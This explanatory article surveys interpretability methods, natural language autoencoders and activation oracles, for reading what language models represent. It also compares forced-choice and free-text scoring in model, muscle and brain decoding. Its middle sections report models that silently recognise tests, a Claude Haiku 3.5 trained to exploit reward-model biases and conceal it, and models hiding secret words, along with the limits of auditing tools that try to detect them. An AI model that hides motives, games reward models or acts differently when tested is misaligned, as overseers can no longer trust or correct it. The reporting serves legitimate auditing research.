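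In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and made its calculator return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They had the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each version, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half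 the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

The experiment supports the claim that the model was planning a rhyme, but not every sentence in the description. The description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. That line was in both versions of the description, so most of its effect on the reconstruction would have cancelled out when the researchers took the difference.

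In a second editing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and applied the resulting difference to those activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

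### Hidden suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description suggested an evaluation. They flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

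With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore more informative than any single percentage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The percentages moved in the expected direction when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from "evaluation", and they tended to fall when the prompts were more realistic.

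It is less clear what these descriptions detect. Some descriptions for SWE-bench named the benchmark, which could mean that the model suspected a test or that its activations reflected a familiar kind of programming problem. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it could also have supplied the benchmark's name from its own knowledge. The method also misses some awareness of being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed this awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did.

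For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a fictitious study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor, also a language model, then had to work out why the model behaved oddly.

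According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the data that created the motive, and the NLA's own training data didn't include the fictitious documents. In successful audits, the auditor typically found an odd behaviour, then descriptions that connected it with known reward-model biases.

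However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the study. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the verbalizer might have drawn on this knowledge instead of reading it from the activations. The answer is useful either way to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but the result is weaker evidence that the NLA could read such a motive in a model whose training it didn't share.

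### Words that turn up for every model

An NLA receives no question that could suggest an answer, but it may still use some words regardless of the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* while trying to find out what further training had changed in a model. They subtracted the original model's activation from the retrained model's at the same point in the same prompt, and had the verbalizer describe the difference.

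Verbalizers learn from ordinary activations, so the researchers first checked whether one could interpret an activation made by adding and subtracting others. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and looked for the fourth word, "queen", in the description. At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions included the fourth word, depending on the model, and almost none included the subtracted one. In cases where the added word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to mention the fourth word, the combined activation still did so in 77% to 82% of descriptions. This is good evidence that the verbalizer was responding to the combined activation, since no text had produced it.

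Blasi Núñez and colleagues then applied the method to models each hiding one of twenty secret words. They used prompts that never mentioned the word and sampled four descriptions of each difference. For most models, the secret word appeared in the descriptions at some token positions, often before the user's prompt began.

As a control, they counted how often the descriptions of each model contained the other models' secret words. Most secret words appeared considerably more often in the descriptions of their own model. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", were common in the descriptions of all the models, which explains why the NLA seemed so good at finding those two words.

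Suppose a word appears in 40% of descriptions of models that are hiding something else. Even if it appeared in every description of the model that was hiding it, finding it in one description would raise the odds that the model is hiding it by a factor of only 2.5. Searching four descriptions for the word would be even less reliable, because if they were independent, at least one would contain the word by accident 87% of the time.

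Further training reduced the problem for one of the two models tested. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six models and for completing word analogies, then tested it on seven other models. For the smaller target, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while most wrong secret words appeared less than 2% of the time. At those rates, finding a word in a description would multiply the odds that it is the secret word by about 18. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

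Comparing descriptions across models can also help an auditor who has no list of candidate words, because a word that appears for every model probably doesn't explain how one of them differs. Identifying the hidden change is harder when it is a broad tendency. The researchers trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and asked an auditing agent to identify the change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle's answers and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA descriptions usually opened with a label for the text's genre and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only briefly. The agent tended to treat the recurring label as the main finding and leave the harmful advice out of its conclusion.

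## The same recordings scored with and without a list of answers

Forced-choice and free-text scores usually come from different experiments, so a gap between them may come from differences in the recordings or the decoder rather than the answer format. In their secret-word tests, Torrielli and colleagues kept the activations and the decoder the same and changed only how the decoder answered. Other studies, on muscle and brain recordings, changed the number of candidates or tested content missing from the training data.

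### One set of activations, two kinds of answer

Each target model had twenty copies, each trained to hint at a different secret word without naming it. The researchers sent every copy 100 messages, such as "Hint me", and recorded its activations at the last ten tokens. They gave these activations to an activation oracle with one of three questions about the secret word. Twenty words, 100 messages and three questions made 6,000 tests for each of four oracles.

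The researchers scored the same tests as free text and as a forced choice among the 20 words. The last column shows how often the forced choice was correct when the free-text answer had named none of the 20.

| Oracle | Free text | Forced choice | Found by forced choice after free text failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 48% |
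| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 32% |

Without the activations, the oracle would get the same input for all twenty words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time in either format. An oracle's general knowledge therefore can't explain these scores, though it could explain scores on the question about a country's currency.

### Why the right word loses to "secret"

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 30%, "password" 20%, and the correct word, "moon", 15%. "Moon" is on a list of 20 words that doesn't include "secret" or "password". Of the other listed words, "snow" gets 2% and the remaining 18 share 3%. All other answers share the remaining 30%. In free text, the most probable answer is "secret". If the oracle has to choose from the list, only the listed words count, and they total 20%. "Moon" has 15 of those 20 points, so its probability rises to 75% and it becomes the most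 probable answer.

This is the surface form competition described earlier. In this example, asking repeatedly would solve the problem, because an oracle that writes "moon" 15% of the time has a 96% chance of writing it at least once in twenty attempts. But when Torrielli and colleagues sampled twenty answers per test, none named the secret word in 44% to 64% of tests, depending on the oracle. In 23% to 30% of those cases, forced choice still found the word, because the oracle scored it above the other nineteen even though it rarely or never wrote it.

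Forced choice can also produce wrong answers on tests that were answered correctly in free text. On Gemma-3-27B, the corrected failures should have added about 18 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 12. About six in every hundred tests must therefore have been answered correctly in free text but wrongly in forced choice.

The format made a similar difference when the researchers asked the oracles how confident they were. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" out of 100 almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The researchers then measured the probability the oracle assigned to each of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of having it write a number. The probability of "very high" was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 64% to 81% of the time, so the oracles had some information about their own accuracy that the written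 numbers didn't reflect.

### What an auditor without the list would learn

These oracles' free answers understate how much information the activations contain, but forced-choice scores overstate what an auditor could learn without knowing that the secret was one of these twenty words.

If an auditor made a list of 20 guesses, forced choice would be right only when the secret was on the list. For Qwen3-8B, the list would have to include the secret 64% of the time to match free text, because 64% of the forced-choice accuracy (64.6%) is the free-text accuracy (41.4%). The list would have to include it 44% of the time for Qwen3.6-27B, 37% for Gemma-2-9B and 79% for Gemma-3-27B. These figures assume that the auditor's words are as easy to tell apart as the original twenty.

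A longer list would cover more possible secrets but add more wrong answers to choose from. Under the normal-curve model described earlier, 64.6% accuracy among 20 words falls to about 18% among 1,000. The real drop would probably be smaller, since the same oracle was right 41.4% of the time with no list. This suggests that the signal is very clear in some tests and faint in others.

Results for individual words fit this explanation. With sampled free answers, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of tests and "rock" in 12%. The Gemma-2-9B oracle found "moon" in 62% but never found "wave" or "song" in 300 tests of each word. An average over twenty words is therefore a poor guide to whether an oracle would find the particular thing a model is hiding.

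Even the free-text scores depended slightly on the list, because the researchers counted the first of the twenty listed words to appear in an answer as the oracle's choice. By their figures, an answer containing a listed word was correct about 97% of the time or more. Without the list, an auditor would have to decide whether "password" was a discovery or a generic reply.

The researchers also used known secrets to choose which layer to read for three of the oracles. On Qwen3.6-27B, activations from the layer halfway through the target gave only 6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. An auditor with no labelled examples might choose that layer and conclude that there was nothing to find.

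Torrielli and colleagues consider a good ranking more important than an exact probability when an auditor has neither candidate answers nor labelled examples, because the auditor would check the most confident answers first. They recommend sampling twenty answers and using the share that agree as the confidence score. Without any tuning, that share differed from the accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle.

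### Leaving the true word off the list

Torrielli and colleagues report no test in which the secret word was missing from the candidates. Researchers could run one on the existing recordings by removing the secret word from each list and scoring the other nineteen. This would measure how well the decoder rejects a list that doesn't contain the answer.

In the example above, removing "moon" leaves 5% of the probability on the list. "Snow" has 2 of those 5 percentage points, so forced choice would return it with 40% confidence. A rule that accepted only answers above 50% confidence would accept "moon" when it was on the list and reject "snow" when "moon" was removed. The test would measure how often such a rule accepts a wrong word. This false-alarm rate is needed to calculate how far to trust an accepted answer.

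Researchers can also reject some of an oracle's free answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on more carefully chosen data and reported modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination. They also sampled several answers and kept only those that recurred often enough. This should remove many invented answers that appear only once, but it might keep a generic answer such as "secret", which can recur more often than the right word.

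### Vague answers and multiple choice

A guess at a secret word is either right or wrong, but many answers about a model's reasoning are too vague to check. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) questioned an oracle about the activations of a model solving problems in subjects such as geometry and physics. A language model judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. One typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most mathematics problems. More specific answers were often wrong. When asked about a problem on melting ice cubes, the oracle referred to fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

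The oracle did better on a four-option multiple-choice test about why the model was changing course in its reasoning. It got 66% of 15 questions right, or about ten. A language model that received the words at that point, such as "Wait", but no activations got 47% right, or about seven. A difference of three questions is too small to rule out luck.

The 47% also shows how much the options can help a model find the answer. In a free-text test of the same kind, a language model given only the nearby words got 0 of 181 answers right. The questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model with almost no information about the reasoning did well once it could choose between plausible explanations. A forced-choice test therefore needs a baseline that includes the options but not the activations.

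The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, then asking again with the options reversed to account for a preference for the last option.

Restricting the answers doesn't help if the oracle can't extract the relevant information. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a key fact, with identical words at the point they examined. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. Its answers for the two versions agreed on this in 53 of 54 pairs, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems.

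In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept producing numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. The researchers note that the correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they did not test this rigorously. Making the oracle choose among several numbers could show whether it had any information about the answer.

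### Fifty familiar sentences and five new ones

A decoder that can output any text can still recognise only familiar content. *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding* (Le, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with electrodes on the face and neck, which record muscle activity. The 27 participants spoke or silently mouthed 50 sentences. The decoder output text letter by letter, with help from a general language model, so in principle it could produce any sentence.

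For each participant, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 26 people, adjusted it using 45 of the participant's sentences, and tested it on the remaining five. In the first version, the other people's training recordings included those five sentences. The researchers then trained a second version without any recordings of the five sentences and tested it on the same 269 recordings.

| Method | Character errors | Word errors |
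|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the 50 sentences | 89.6% | 115.1% |
| Closest match among the 50 sentences | 60.3% | 76.1% |
| Decoder trained on other people saying the test sentences | 21.7% | 31.9% |
| Decoder trained without the test sentences | 78.6% | 99.9% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Removing the five sentences from training made the results worse for all 27 people and left almost no words correct. The decoder trained without them also trained for twice as many rounds, so the missing sentences weren't the only difference, but it had lost only about a tenth of its training material.

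The closest-match method compared each test recording with the same person's other recordings of all 50 sentences. It chose the right sentence 32.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. The first decoder did much better, but Le and colleagues point out that this doesn't show it could build sentences from smaller parts. A decoder that recognised the right sentence three times in four, and otherwise returned one of the 50 at random, would have a character error rate of about 22% and a word error rate of about 29%. Those rates are close to the actual results, although the decoder spelled out its answers.

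Muscle signals may still be suitable for open-ended decoding, despite the failure on new sentences. Le and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had trained on nearly 19 hours of one person's speech, and they say that earlier work achieved open-vocabulary decoding. Their own participants repeated just 50 sentences many times. As with the image decoders, variety in the training data may matter more than the number of recordings.

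### One participant's scans, 50% chance or 0.6%

Changing the number of candidates can make the same brain recordings look easy or hard to decode. In *Brain2Word*, Affolter, Egressy and colleagues (2020) used fMRI scans of 15 people reading 180 words, training the decoder on 14 people and testing it on the one left out. For the participant they used to develop the method, the decoder was right 86.4% of the time in pairwise tests (chance is 50%) and 6.3% of the time when choosing among all 180 words (chance is 0.6%). Accuracy on the 180-word test averaged 5.2% for the other 14 people.

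The two scores come from versions of the decoder with different final layers, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But list length can explain nearly all the difference. Each pairwise test matched two scans with two words, which is easier than choosing between two words for one scan. After adjusting for this, the normal-curve model predicts about 7% accuracy among 180 words.

Affolter and colleagues also used the decoder's top five words to steer text written by GPT-2, a language model. The right word appeared an average of 0.52 times per 30-token passage, and never without steering. However, they included only scans for which the top five already contained the right word, and they had to know the answer to select those scans. For people outside the training data, the right word was in the top five about 14% of the time, and on the other scans all five steering words would have been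 wrong.

### Words seen and unseen in training

A stricter test is whether a decoder can recognise a word it wasn't trained on. In *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, the preprint of their EEG and MEG study, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2024) grouped test words by how often they had occurred in training. Their decoder predicts a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, then ranks the words in a fixed vocabulary by how closely they match. The right word reached the top ten more often than chance even when it had never appeared in training, though less often than familiar words did.

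Rarity may explain some of that gap, because even among familiar words, accuracy rose with the number of times a word had occurred. Identifying the general subject could also be enough to get an unseen word into the top ten. The decoder's first five guesses for "night", for example, included "evening", "hour" and "bed". The result is still more encouraging than the muscle study's, perhaps because the participants read or heard hundreds or thousands of different sentences in each dataset.

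d'Ascoli and colleagues also kept the same 50 common words as targets while increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 1,600. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. This measured the effect of adding wrong answers, but not whether the decoder could identify the less common words that a longer list is meant to cover.

With only 50 candidates, the decoder's first choice was right 20% of the time. When one participant heard "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle", the decoder produced "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall". Even for this, the decoder needed a fixed vocabulary and the exact start time of each word.
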